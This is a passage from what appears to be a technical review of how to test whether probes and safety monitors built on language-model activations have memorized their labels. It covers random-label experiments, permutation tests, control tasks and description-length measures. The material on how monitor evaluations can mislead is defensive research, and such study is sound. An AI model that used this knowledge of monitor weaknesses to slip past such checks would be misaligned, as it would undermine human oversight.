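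All of these capacity figures also depend on how hard the researchers tried to make the model memorize as much as possible. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times but only 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, showed them each fact up to 40,000 times and searched automatically for the best training settings. The width a model needed to memorize N facts grew only in proportion to log N, much more slowly than a fixed number of bits per parameter would suggest. But the vocabulary grew with the number of facts, and so did its table of learned vectors, which could have stored much of the information.

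One proof shows that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorize N labels. This doesn't make the measured figures wrong, because the parameters would need far more precision than they normally have. A million random binary labels carry a million bits, so a thousand parameters would have to hold about a thousand bits each, and computers normally use 16 or 32 bits per parameter.

A fine-tuned model may memorize far less than its capacity allows. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.2-million-parameter adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, a task that the underlying model could already mostly do. They estimate that the adapter stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples, out of a capacity of probably millions of bits. But when they planted arbitrary two-digit codes in the training data of another task, the adapter retained an average of 5.4 of a code's 6.6 bits after seeing it 12 times.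 Mislabelled examples in a monitor's training data are more like the codes than the additions, because wrong labels don't follow from a general rule.

### Patterns before noise

The idea that networks learn patterns first and memorize later goes back to *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017). It extended the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues by tracking networks throughout training instead of only at the end. When between 20% and 80% of the labels in small-image datasets were randomized, accuracy on correctly labeled validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it memorized the rest.

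They also tested whether regularisation could suppress memorization without harming real learning. For each setting, they trained one network on real labels and another on random ones, then compared the first network's validation accuracy with the second's training accuracy. Dropout worked best, considerably reducing the fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy on real images. In *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain labels) all reduced random-label accuracy too.

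Researchers have since found the same order in fine-tuned language models, which are closer to monitors. For *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They first shuffled up to half of the labels. BERT learned the general task, then its performance levelled off for several passes through the data. During this plateau, it gave the mislabelled words their correct labels, and it started to memorize the wrong labels only afterwards. With 30% noise, a model from the plateau lost only 0.9% of its validation performance. The loss on each training example during the plateau was also enough to identify the mislabelled ones with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) above 90%.

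A network with the same design but random starting weights had no such plateau. Tan and colleagues, however, found that pretraining added no storage for random sequences. The two results come from different models and tasks, but they are consistent if pretraining delays memorization without reducing how much a model can eventually memorize.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) describes a similar sequence in language models trained on addition problems such as 3012 + 2473, some of them labeled with wrong answers. The models first gave the correct sum even for the mislabeled problems, then later switched to the wrong answers. By the end, they had memorized nearly all the wrong labels and still solved nearly all the new problems. Fitting noise almost perfectly therefore doesn't rule out excellent performance on new data.

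Models usually learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels, but there are two important exceptions. The first is real labelling mistakes, which are not random. *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) fine-tuned a language model on the same sentences with either real or simulated errors. The real errors came from experts, crowd workers and automatic methods, including GPT-3.5. The simulated ones confused the same categories about as often but fell on random words. The model ignored the simulated errors at first and memorized them much later, but it fitted the real ones from the beginning. After 100 passes through the data, it had fitted both almost perfectly. In a shorter run, expert errors in 5.5% of the labels lowered the F1 score on clean test data from 94.0 to 89.8, while a similar amount of simulated error lowered it only to 93.7.

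The team's explanation is that real errors follow patterns that a model can learn. An annotator who wrongly marks one question about medication as harmful will probably mark others the same way. A test with random labels may therefore underestimate how quickly a monitor learns the mistakes in its training data.

The second exception is training that processes the entire dataset before each update, rather than the usual small batch of examples. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks this way on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and on handwritten digits. In both cases, the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones. Liu and Lu suggest that each wrong label initially has a larger effect on the weights than each right one does. The networks still learned the arithmetic. Even with 80% of the labels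 wrong, Liu and Lu recovered almost perfect test accuracy by keeping only the strongest repeating pattern in each unit's weights. Stopping early may therefore not prevent memorization when a developer trains on the full dataset at every step.

### What random-label fit can still distinguish

If these results carry over, almost any fine-tuned monitor would eventually fit its entire training set even if the labels were random. We would therefore learn little about a particular monitor from its final training score, which also doesn't determine how the monitor responds to new inputs. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had perfectly fitted the same random labels gave substantially different answers on unseen images.

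The speed of fitting varies much more. A monitor that could memorize a million labels can still have a low random-label fit if its developers train it only briefly. Suppose two teams fine-tune the same model on the same data, one for two passes and the other for fifty. The first monitor might fit 55% of labels assigned by coin flip and the second 100%, so a perfect training score on the real labels would be much stronger evidence against memorization for the first monitor.

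In Song and Ye's experiments, the number of passes through the data needed to memorize random labels depended mainly on how much of the model's capacity the labels would fill. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. These numbers apply only to their tiny, heavily regularised models, but *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also reports that larger models need fewer presentations to memorize a random sequence, and that large ones can need only one. A large monitor may therefore memorize training data even in a single pass.

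Comparing how quickly a monitor fits real and random labels under the same procedure is more useful. If it reaches 95% training accuracy after one pass on the real labels but takes twenty on random ones, it has learned some pattern in the real labels faster than it could memorize them. If both take about twenty passes, it may be memorizing the real labels too. Arpit and colleagues found that adding training examples lengthened training much more when a large share of the data was noise, so repeating the comparison on half the data would provide a second check.

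Developers can test whether a monitor learns general patterns before it memorizes examples by flipping a few percent of the real labels at random and scoring the monitor on those examples after every pass through the training data. It should predict the original labels at first and the flipped ones later. The switch shows when memorization begins, and developers can compare that with when training normally stops. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024) supports looking at the period before memorization. Across several models and reasoning tasks, a fine-tuned model's accuracy on training examples before it memorized them closely matched its final accuracy on test examples.

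Measured memorization speed depends on whether dropout is on during scoring and on the weights a run starts from. Song and Ye counted a dataset as memorized when training accuracy reached 99% with dropout on. When they turned dropout off for scoring, the same models took between half and a fourteenth as long to reach that threshold. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, models that had already memorized random sequences memorized new ones faster. Each random-label run should therefore start from the original pretrained weights.

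## Testing a monitor on held-out data after shuffling its labels

The random-label runs in the last two sections score a monitor on the same examples it trained on. Many published probes come with a different check, in which researchers shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and score it on held-out data. The score is usually near chance. Even a probe that can memorize its entire training set scores at chance on held-out data, provided that the split is clean, so this result isn't evidence that the probe can't fit arbitrary labels, though some authors treat it as such. The check can reveal whether information about the held-out labels leaked into training, or whether choices the researchers made along the way inflated the score.

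### The permutation test

Markus Ojala and Gemma Garriga set out the permutation test for classifiers in 2010. For a monitor, it works as follows:

1. Train the monitor on the real labels and record its held-out score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples. This keeps the number of harmful and harmless labels but breaks their connection with the inputs.
3. Rerun the whole pipeline on the shuffled labels, including every choice that depended on the labels, and record the new held-out score.
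4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffles that scored at least as well as the real labels, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe has a held-out AUROC of 0.80, and 4 of 999 shuffles score at least 0.80. Then p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The added 1s count the real labelling, because if the labels had nothing to do with the inputs, it would be just another random order, equally likely to take any rank. The smallest possible p is therefore 1 divided by one more than the number of shuffles. A team needs at least 19 shuffles to reach 0.05, and 100 shuffles can't give a p below 1/101, or about 0.0099.

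### Why capacity does not raise the held-out score

A monitor of any capacity gets about half of the coin-flip labels right on held-out examples, because it can only guess them. A least-squares probe does better on its training examples only because each output is a weighted sum of labels that includes the example's own. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a study of how to detect that a language model has trained on benchmark questions, also writes a ridge-regression probe's held-out outputs as weighted sums of labels, but with zero weight on the example's own label and every other label in its fold (the part of the data held out together with it). The 3,584-weight probe that fits about 85% of coin flips on 7,000 training examples would therefore get only about 50% right on held-out ones.

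In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They used 800 training statements and four language models, whose activations have between 2,304 and 4,096 numbers. Each probe had at least 2.88 weights per training statement, so by Cover's theorem it could almost certainly have separated any labelling of those statements. When the team shuffled the training labels, the AUROC on the test statements averaged 0.488 over all layers. They conclude that the probe is not reading "spurious structure in the hidden states". The score of the probe trained on the real labels does seem to depend on those labels, but a probe that had memorized all 800 shuffled labels would have produced the same 0.488.

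In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that sorts questions into three classes, according to whether the retrieved documents are sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. With real labels, its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 language models. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.332 on the 13 models they list, almost exactly one in three. They conclude that the real accuracy depends on meaningful labels and that the probe is not "simply separating arbitrary classes". The first conclusion is right, but testing the second requires the probe's training accuracy on the shuffled labels. With about 5,000 training examples and, for many of the models, thousands of weights, the probe probably could have fitted most of those labels.

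Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, studied models that answer questions about images. They trained a linear probe to detect from a model's activations whether they had replaced the image with a black one. At its best layer, the probe was at least 99% accurate in all nine models. To check whether the probe could separate any two sets of inputs this well, they split 1,000 activations from ordinary images into two random halves and trained the same probe to distinguish them. In the three models they tested, held-out accuracy averaged 0.486, 0.485 and 0.478 across layers, and no layer exceeded 0.53. They used only one random split, and accuracy measured on 1,000 examples varies by about 0.016 by chance, so these averages are consistent with guessing.

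They conclude that the probe's success does not come from "a generic separability of arbitrary partitions". But arbitrary partitions were partly separable on the training data. The team had compressed each activation to 128 numbers and trained on 800 examples at a time, and by the least-squares formula such a probe fits about 67% of its random training labels. Without the compression, it could have fitted all of them, and the held-out accuracy would still have been about 0.5. Splitting one collection into random halves also can't show whether any two *different* kinds of image are easy to tell apart. They may be, since the probe separated ordinary images from random noise just as well as from black images. Comparing, say, indoor and outdoor photographs would be more informative.

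Braun treats a score clearly above chance after shuffling as evidence of a leak. Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled requests and keeps only the 20 activation numbers, out of 3,584, that correlate best with the labels, before setting aside a test set. Because the test labels helped choose the features, the AUROC on the test set will be about 0.73 even if the labels were assigned by coin flip and the activation numbers are independent of one another. The permutation test exposes this leak if the team repeats the choice of features after every shuffle. If the team chooses the features once, using the real labels, and shuffles afterwards, the shuffled scores will be about 0.5 and the leak will go unnoticed.

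### The best layer has to be chosen again in every shuffle

Choosing a layer by its test score is a milder version of the same problem. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe at every second layer of each language model and tested it on statements in four styles (textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial). For each model and style, they reported the layer with the highest AUROC on those same test statements.

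The average of 0.488 covers all layers, so it is the wrong comparison for the main results, which cover only the best ones. The shuffled scores for the best layers average 0.557 over the 16 combinations of model and style. The highest is 0.622, for Gemma-3-4B on patient-style statements. On 200 test statements, the AUROC of a guessing probe has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the best of 15 independent guessing probes would average about 0.57. There were about 240 probes across all 16 combinations, and if they were independent, the best guessing probe would typically reach about 0.615. Selection therefore seems enough to explain the 0.622 without a leak.

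The correction hardly matters for textbook-style statements, because the real labels gave an average of 0.775 and the shuffled ones 0.539. It matters a lot for clinical notes, where the averages were 0.631 and 0.578. The improvement from real labels on clinical notes is 0.143 when measured against 0.488, but only 0.053 when measured against the best shuffled layers.

To make the comparison fair, a team can retrain the probe at every layer after each shuffle, keep the best score from each shuffle, and compare the real best score with those. One of Braun's formulas does this by taking the maximum over layers inside each shuffle. Alternatively, the team can choose the layer on separate validation data, so the test labels don't influence the choice. Huq and colleagues did this, and their shuffled accuracies stayed between 0.326 and 0.341 for every model. The same applies to any other choice a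 team might make by looking at test scores, such as the token position or the strength of a penalty.

### Thousands of shuffles from one matrix

Repeating everything can be expensive. With 1,000 shuffles, 25 sets of activations (the embeddings and 24 layers) and five folds, a team would have to train 125,000 probes. Braun avoids this by using ridge regression, whose held-out outputs can be written as

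û = Πy

Here y is the list of labels, coded as +1 and −1, and û is the list of held-out outputs. The matrix Π depends on the activations, the folds and the penalty, but not on the labels. A team can therefore compute Π once per layer and multiply it by each set of shuffled labels, which gives exactly the same outputs as retraining. For 2,000 examples, all 1,000 shuffles at every layer take about 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

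Logistic regression has no such shortcut, because its outputs are not weighted sums of the labels. Braun expects the two kinds of probe to rank layers similarly but lists this as something still to check. The shortcut also requires the same penalty for every shuffle. If a team uses the labels to choose the penalty, it should compute Π for each candidate value and choose the penalty again in each shuffle, which still takes little compute.

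Keeping the trained probe fixed and resampling only the test examples takes less compute than the permutation test, but it ignores how much the probe would change with different training labels. In Braun's simulations with no signal to detect, a test at the 5% level should give false alarms in at most 5% of runs. The resampling method gave them in 3.0% to 8.7% of runs, and the permutation test in 2.0% to 2.5%.

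Even a test that retrains the probe can miss a source of random variation. Braun's method subtracts a baseline to correct for superficial differences between the benchmark questions and the comparison questions, and it estimates that baseline from a random split of the comparison questions. On one real language model, shuffles that kept the baseline fixed gave p = 0.0075. When Braun accounted for the baseline's random variation, p rose to 0.0745.

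### Shuffling patients, conversations and templates

The test assumes that if the labels had no connection with the inputs, every order of the labels would be equally likely. This assumption fails when several examples come from the same person or conversation and share a label. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, handles two versions of this problem. The study uses recordings of brain activity cut into four-second pieces. Pretrained networks called encoders, including REVE and BIOT, turn each piece into a vector, and a probe classifies the vectors.

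In the seizure data, each of the 23 patients has pieces from during seizures and pieces from between them. Zare shuffled the labels within each patient, so every patient kept the same number of seizure pieces. In the dementia data, each participant has one diagnosis, so Zare shuffled the diagnoses among participants and applied each new diagnosis to all of that participant's pieces. Every test used 100 shuffles and the same folds as the original analysis.

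| Task and encoder | Labels shuffled | AUROC, real labels | AUROC, shuffled labels (mean ± standard deviation) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure, REVE | Within each patient | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, BIOT | Between participants | 0.836 | 0.503 ± 0.073 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, BIOT | Between participants | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 0.0198 |
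| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, REVE (one averaged vector per person) | Between participants | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 0.0990 |

The shuffled scores vary much more when labels are shuffled by participant than when they are shuffled by piece. The comparison of Alzheimer's patients with healthy people has 13,170 pieces but only 65 participants. If Zare had shuffled the pieces individually, the standard deviation would have been about 0.005, and an AUROC of 0.55 would have looked ten standard deviations better than chance. With the participants shuffled, 0.55 is well within one standard deviation of chance. In the last row, nine of the 100 shuffles scored at least as high as the real diagnoses, so the AUROC of 0.670 in that row is weak evidence.

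Zare presents the test as a way to tell real label structure from "probe capacity on high-dimensional embeddings", but the results show why it can't measure capacity. In another analysis, the probe had 38,912 numbers for each of the 65 participants, far more than it needed to fit any assignment of diagnoses, yet its AUROC with shuffled labels averaged 0.507, about chance.

A monitor's training data often has the same structure. If a team cuts conversations into stretches and gives each stretch its conversation's label, it should shuffle labels between whole conversations. If a template generates only harmful requests, the team should give all of them the same shuffled label. But if each template has a harmful and a harmless version, the team should shuffle the labels within each template. The statements of Mishra and colleagues come in such pairs, with one right and one wrong answer to each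 question.

Grouping also determines which leaks the test can detect. Suppose a careless split puts stretches of the same conversation in both the training and the test data. If the team shuffles labels stretch by stretch, stretches from the same conversation get unrelated labels, so the score stays at chance and the test misses the overlap. If the team shuffles by conversation, the probe can match a test stretch to its training conversation and reuse that conversation's random label, so the score rises above chance. In this case capacity does help on held-out data. Control tasks, covered in the next section, create such an overlap on purpose.

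### Information that was already in the model's output

A small p-value means that the labels and the activations are related, but it doesn't show where the relation comes from. Zare repeated the comparison of Alzheimer's patients with healthy people using a BIOT encoder with random weights. The AUROC was 0.835, against 0.836 for the pretrained encoder, which had passed the permutation test with the smallest possible p-value. The relation between the activations and the real diagnoses apparently didn't depend on pretraining.

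The information a probe finds in a language model may already be available in the model's output. Mishra and colleagues also asked each language model whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". For the two larger models, this worked about as well as the probe, with an average AUROC within 0.01 of the probe's.

A team might test whether a probe adds anything by shuffling its features instead of the labels. It would train one probe on the model's output and the real activations, and another on the output and activations shuffled among the examples. If the first does better, the activations may contain information that the output lacks, or they may only present the output's information in a more convenient form. The shuffle removes both advantages, because it also breaks the connection between the activations and the output.

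Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. A model outputs −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and is right more often at −1 and 1 than at 0. A linear probe on the output alone can't use this pattern, because accuracy falls and then rises as the output increases. Adding the square of the output improves the probe, even though the square contains no information that the output doesn't. A shuffled square wouldn't help, so comparing the two would make the real square look like new information.

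They measured how often such comparisons go wrong on six image classifiers. The features were routing signals, which control how an input passes through the network. To ensure that routing held no information about the labels beyond the classifier's confidence, they replaced the real labels (whether the classifier was right) with random ones drawn using only that confidence. Small neural-network probes still appeared to do better with real routing than with globally shuffled routing in 308 of 1,920 evaluations. Shuffling only among examples with similar outputs reduced these false gains slightly, to 293. Linear probes produced 17 false gains with global shuffling and 12 with the restricted shuffling.

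The main cause of those false gains was the rule for stopping training, not the broken connection. Liang and colleagues stopped training the neural-network probes at the point of best validation accuracy, but the comparison scored the probes' probabilities. When they chose the stopping point by the quality of the probabilities instead, the 308 fell to 27 and the 293 to 26. Here again, a choice inside the pipeline produced an effect that a reader could mistake for information in the activations.

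Their alternative is a conditional permutation test. It estimates which routing signals tend to occur with which outputs, then reassigns the signals in a way that preserves this relation. They retrained the probe on 79 such reassignments and ranked the real result among them. The test gave false alarms in 59 of 3,840 evaluations, but this rate is not guaranteed because the test only approximates how routing depends on the output. When the team planted a weak signal in the routing, the conditional test detected it in 11 of 20 runs in one setting and 10 of 20 in another, while a plain comparison with and without routing, using the corrected stopping rule, detected it in none. On the real labels, the test found repeated evidence of extra information in 12 of 176 combinations of classifier family, probe and type of output, but real routing did not also reliably beat the same number of random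 features in any of the 12.

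## Control tasks: random labels learned by recognising the input

When the training and test data contain parts of the same conversation, a probe can score well by recognising the conversation and reusing its label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this effect. Researchers at the time were training probes on language models' activations to test whether the models represented grammar. High accuracy could mean that they did, or only that the probe had learned to recognise each word and output its usual label.

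Their main example is part-of-speech tagging. The probe takes the activations for one word in a sentence and assigns the word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred. If "river" was assigned "adverb", it kept that tag in every training and test sentence. Neither grammar nor meaning helps predict these tags, so a probe can do well on held-out sentences only by recognising words and remembering their tags. The draw favoured common tags, which kept the mix of labels close to the real one.

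Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In a second pair of tasks, the real task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the noun that an adjective modifies. The control task randomly assigned each distinct word one of three targets: itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word.

The probes used activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. The table gives held-out accuracy in percent, first with default settings and then with settings that Hewitt and Liang chose for high selectivity. A bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words.

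| Probe | Tagging: real | Tagging: control | Selectivity | Dependency: real | Dependency: control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, tuned | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
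| One hidden layer, tuned | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers, tuned | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

With default settings, linear and multilayer probes are almost equally accurate at part-of-speech tagging, but multilayer probes score more than 20 points higher on the control task. A multilayer probe's tagging accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than a linear probe's that ELMo represents parts of speech.

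Control accuracy differs from random-label fit. The linear tagging probe has about 46,000 weights, and the training data contain about 950,000 words. If every occurrence of a word had its own random tag, the probe could do little better than guess, even on its training data. It gets 71% on the control task because common words make up most of any text and each keeps the same tag throughout.

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of making the probes more selective. Limiting the rank of the weights or the number of hidden units worked best for tagging. Using 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 in the probe with one hidden layer lowered real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 12.2 points. Weight decay worked better for dependencies, though it lowered the same type of probe's real accuracy by 1.8 points. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences raised selectivity for tagging,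 presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn what nouns have in common than to memorize thousands of separate words. For dependencies, it lowered real accuracy too much.

Dropout didn't reliably help, although it had been the best method in the image experiments of Arpit and colleagues. Each random label in those experiments belonged to a single image. In the control tasks, a common word appears with the same random tag thousands of times, which is probably enough for a probe to learn the tag despite dropout.

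### Should researchers weaken their probes?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They define what activations R encode about a tag T as mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe gives an upper limit. If the probe assigns probability p to the correct tag, its loss on that word is −log₂ p bits, and its average loss on new data can't be below H(T | R), apart from sampling error. In their English data, H(T) is 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT's activations has an average loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations carry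 at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe with an average loss of 0.50 bits would have shown only that they carry at least 3.11 bits.

If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone could in principle reconstruct each sentence from its activations. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under this definition, the activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, which leaves nothing for a probe to discover. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information.

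Their experiments support that conclusion. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. With perfect probes, BERT could never do worse than fastText, because its activations also identify the word. But even with the best of 50 trained probes for each, BERT did better at tagging in only five of eleven languages. The information activations contain in principle is evidently a poor guide to what a trained probe will extract.

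Pimentel and colleagues also consider the control task unfair. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best possible solution is therefore a look-up table with no learned weights, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing. They question penalizing memorization, because learning a language depends on it.

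The dependency results partly support this objection. The default probe with one hidden layer has a selectivity of −0.7, but it can't have found 92% of the real dependencies just by recognising single words, because the word that "river" depends on is in a different place in each sentence. Selectivity is therefore not the accuracy that remains after subtracting memorization. A high control accuracy shows that the probe can recognise words, which undermines the real score only if the word largely determines the real label, as it usually does for parts of speech.

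A later experiment suggests that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) gave the same control task to probes on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and to probes on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. A multilayer probe scored 69.6% on the trained model and 45.7% on the random one. A linear probe scored 48.8% and 35.8%. Since the probes and labels were the same, the activations must account for the difference. Hewitt and Liang's own results had already suggested that the activations matter, although they wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Their linear tagging probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, where they suspected that words were harder to identify.

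Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, so a team can't apply a figure from one language model or layer to another. But Cover's count would be the same for the trained model and the random one, provided that both sets of activations are in general position.

### Counting bits instead of tuning the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by how far a probe can compress the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With the version that Voita and Titov call the online code, they proceed as follows:

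1. Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob separately train the same probe, from the same starting weights, on all the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, roughly doubling the amount of data each time, until Bob has every label.

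The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1), summed over i from 1 to S − 1

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, S is the number of blocks, and pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the correct labels in the next one. In practice nobody sends anything. Voita and Titov's schedule starts with 0.1% of the data and requires training ten probes.

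If 1,000 harmful-or-harmless labels are split into a block of 100 and a block of 900, the first block takes 100 bits to encode. If a probe trained on that block gives each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.9, those labels take 0.152 bits each, and the total is about 237 bits. If the labels are independent coin flips, the expected total is at least 1,000 bits for any probe, because the probe has to predict each label before training on it. An overconfident probe has a higher expected total, because each correct label to which it gives a probability of only 1% takes 6.6 bits.

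Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. Layer 0 of ELMo represents each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
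| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense, since a word's random tag never depends on its context and its real tag sometimes does. But the random tags take 75% more bits. The probe can learn a word's random tag only from examples of that word, whereas it can predict a new word's real tag from similar words.

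Code length needs less tuning than selectivity because it counts the mistakes a probe makes while it has little data. Selectivity uses only accuracy at the end of training, when a large probe may have memorized most words. Across ten probes with one or two hidden layers and 50 to 1,000 units per layer, selectivity on layer 0 ranged from −3.6 to +1.0, so even its sign depended on the choice of probe. For the same probes, code length ranged from 163 to 173 kilobits for the real tags and from 275 to 438 kilobits for the control tags.

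The code length for control tags varied by a factor of 1.6, so the gap between real and control tags is less stable than these results might suggest. The control length also rose from layer to layer, so code length on a control task depends on the activations, just as control accuracy does.

### Reading a representation and detecting danger

A strong probe can mislead researchers who want to know what a language model represents. If a multilayer probe combines scattered clues to classify a statement as false, its success doesn't show that the language model represents truth. For a safety team that wants to block dangerous requests, it doesn't matter whether the language model or the probe identifies them. In Hewitt and Liang's default results, the dependency probe with two hidden layers is 4.9 points more accurate on held-out sentences than the bilinear one. A team that needed those predictions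 should use the two-layer probe, despite its selectivity of 1.9, if it is also more accurate on data like those it will be used on.

High selectivity doesn't guarantee that a monitor detects what its name suggests. Barez and colleagues overstate what it shows when they write that it indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". A probe might learn to treat the word "trivial" as a sign of a low-stakes conversation, a flaw that McKenzie and colleagues tried to remove from their training data. The probe would do well on the real task but badly on the control task, where each scenario has a random label that the word doesn't predict. Its selectivity would therefore be high.

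In a similar case from lie detection, one check in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) used inserted responses that stated no value, so they all had the same lying label. Probes could still identify which instruction the language model had received. Alongside random labels, Braun therefore requires a second baseline, which is the strongest classifier a researcher can build from surface differences between the two sets of inputs.

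### Something has to recur in the test data

A control task measures recognition only if the same item appears in the probe's training and test data. For Hewitt and Liang, that item was the word. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), it is a position in a chain of reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas took a language model's activations at one token of its step-by-step reasoning and inserted them into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained a probe to predict whether the inserted activations would lead to the correct answer.

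On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks. The researchers had held out whole questions, but the same token positions recur across chains, and activations from early positions led to the right answer more often. The probe could therefore have relied partly on position. To test this, the researchers gave each position one random label, the same in every chain, and trained a control probe to predict those labels. The control probe's AUROC was 0.615, so the selectivity, measured here as the difference between the two AUROCs, is 0.221.

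They also ran a control that kept each position's real success rate but shuffled which questions succeeded there. The probe in this control reached only 0.552, which is a better estimate than 0.615 of how much position contributes to the real score. The 0.615 measures how well a probe can recognise positions when the task requires nothing else.

Some recent controls follow Hewitt and Liang in name but are closer to independent label shuffling. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) trained matched control probes on small networks that process sequences, for instance to track whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. Each sequence received all the labels from another sequence. On this task, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. This rules out position as the explanation for the real probes' accuracy. But recognising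 an old sequence doesn't help a probe label a new one, so the result doesn't measure the probe's capacity.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns each multiple-choice question a fixed random answer and attributes any control accuracy above chance to probe capacity. If each question has only one example, the same objection applies, and selectivity is just the real accuracy minus chance.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does not use a control task for its character-counting probes, on the ground that control tasks guard against memorized links between words and labels. But a word also determines how many times a letter occurs in it, so a probe could memorize these counts too. Leaving out the control is safe only if the probe is tested on words it was not trained on.

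Control tasks can also show that a score was badly chosen. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counted a probe as correct if the right answer was among its ten highest-ranked guesses. On a task about the colours of objects, a probe on a Llama model scored 82% with real labels and 88% with control labels. The control probe matched or beat the real one in all six language models tested. The task had only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by always listing the same ones.

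### One random label per template or user

The recurring element in monitor data is usually a scenario, a template or a user. To build the control task, a team flips a coin for each template and uses the result to label every conversation made from it. Suppose there are 200 templates, each producing 50 conversations that are either all harmful or all harmless, and a monitor gets an AUROC of 0.97 on a random split of the conversations. If a monitor retrained on the coin-flip labels gets 0.95 on the same split, recognising templates could explain almost all of the original score.

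Medical researchers have run this experiment on people and animals. In *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist*, Carlson, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2025) used 58,135 one-second segments of brain recordings from 26 mice. They trained a network with just 10 hidden units to predict three labels: whether the mouse was in a stressful situation, which of two genotypes it had, and the result of a coin flip made once per mouse. The table shows the AUROC on held-out data.

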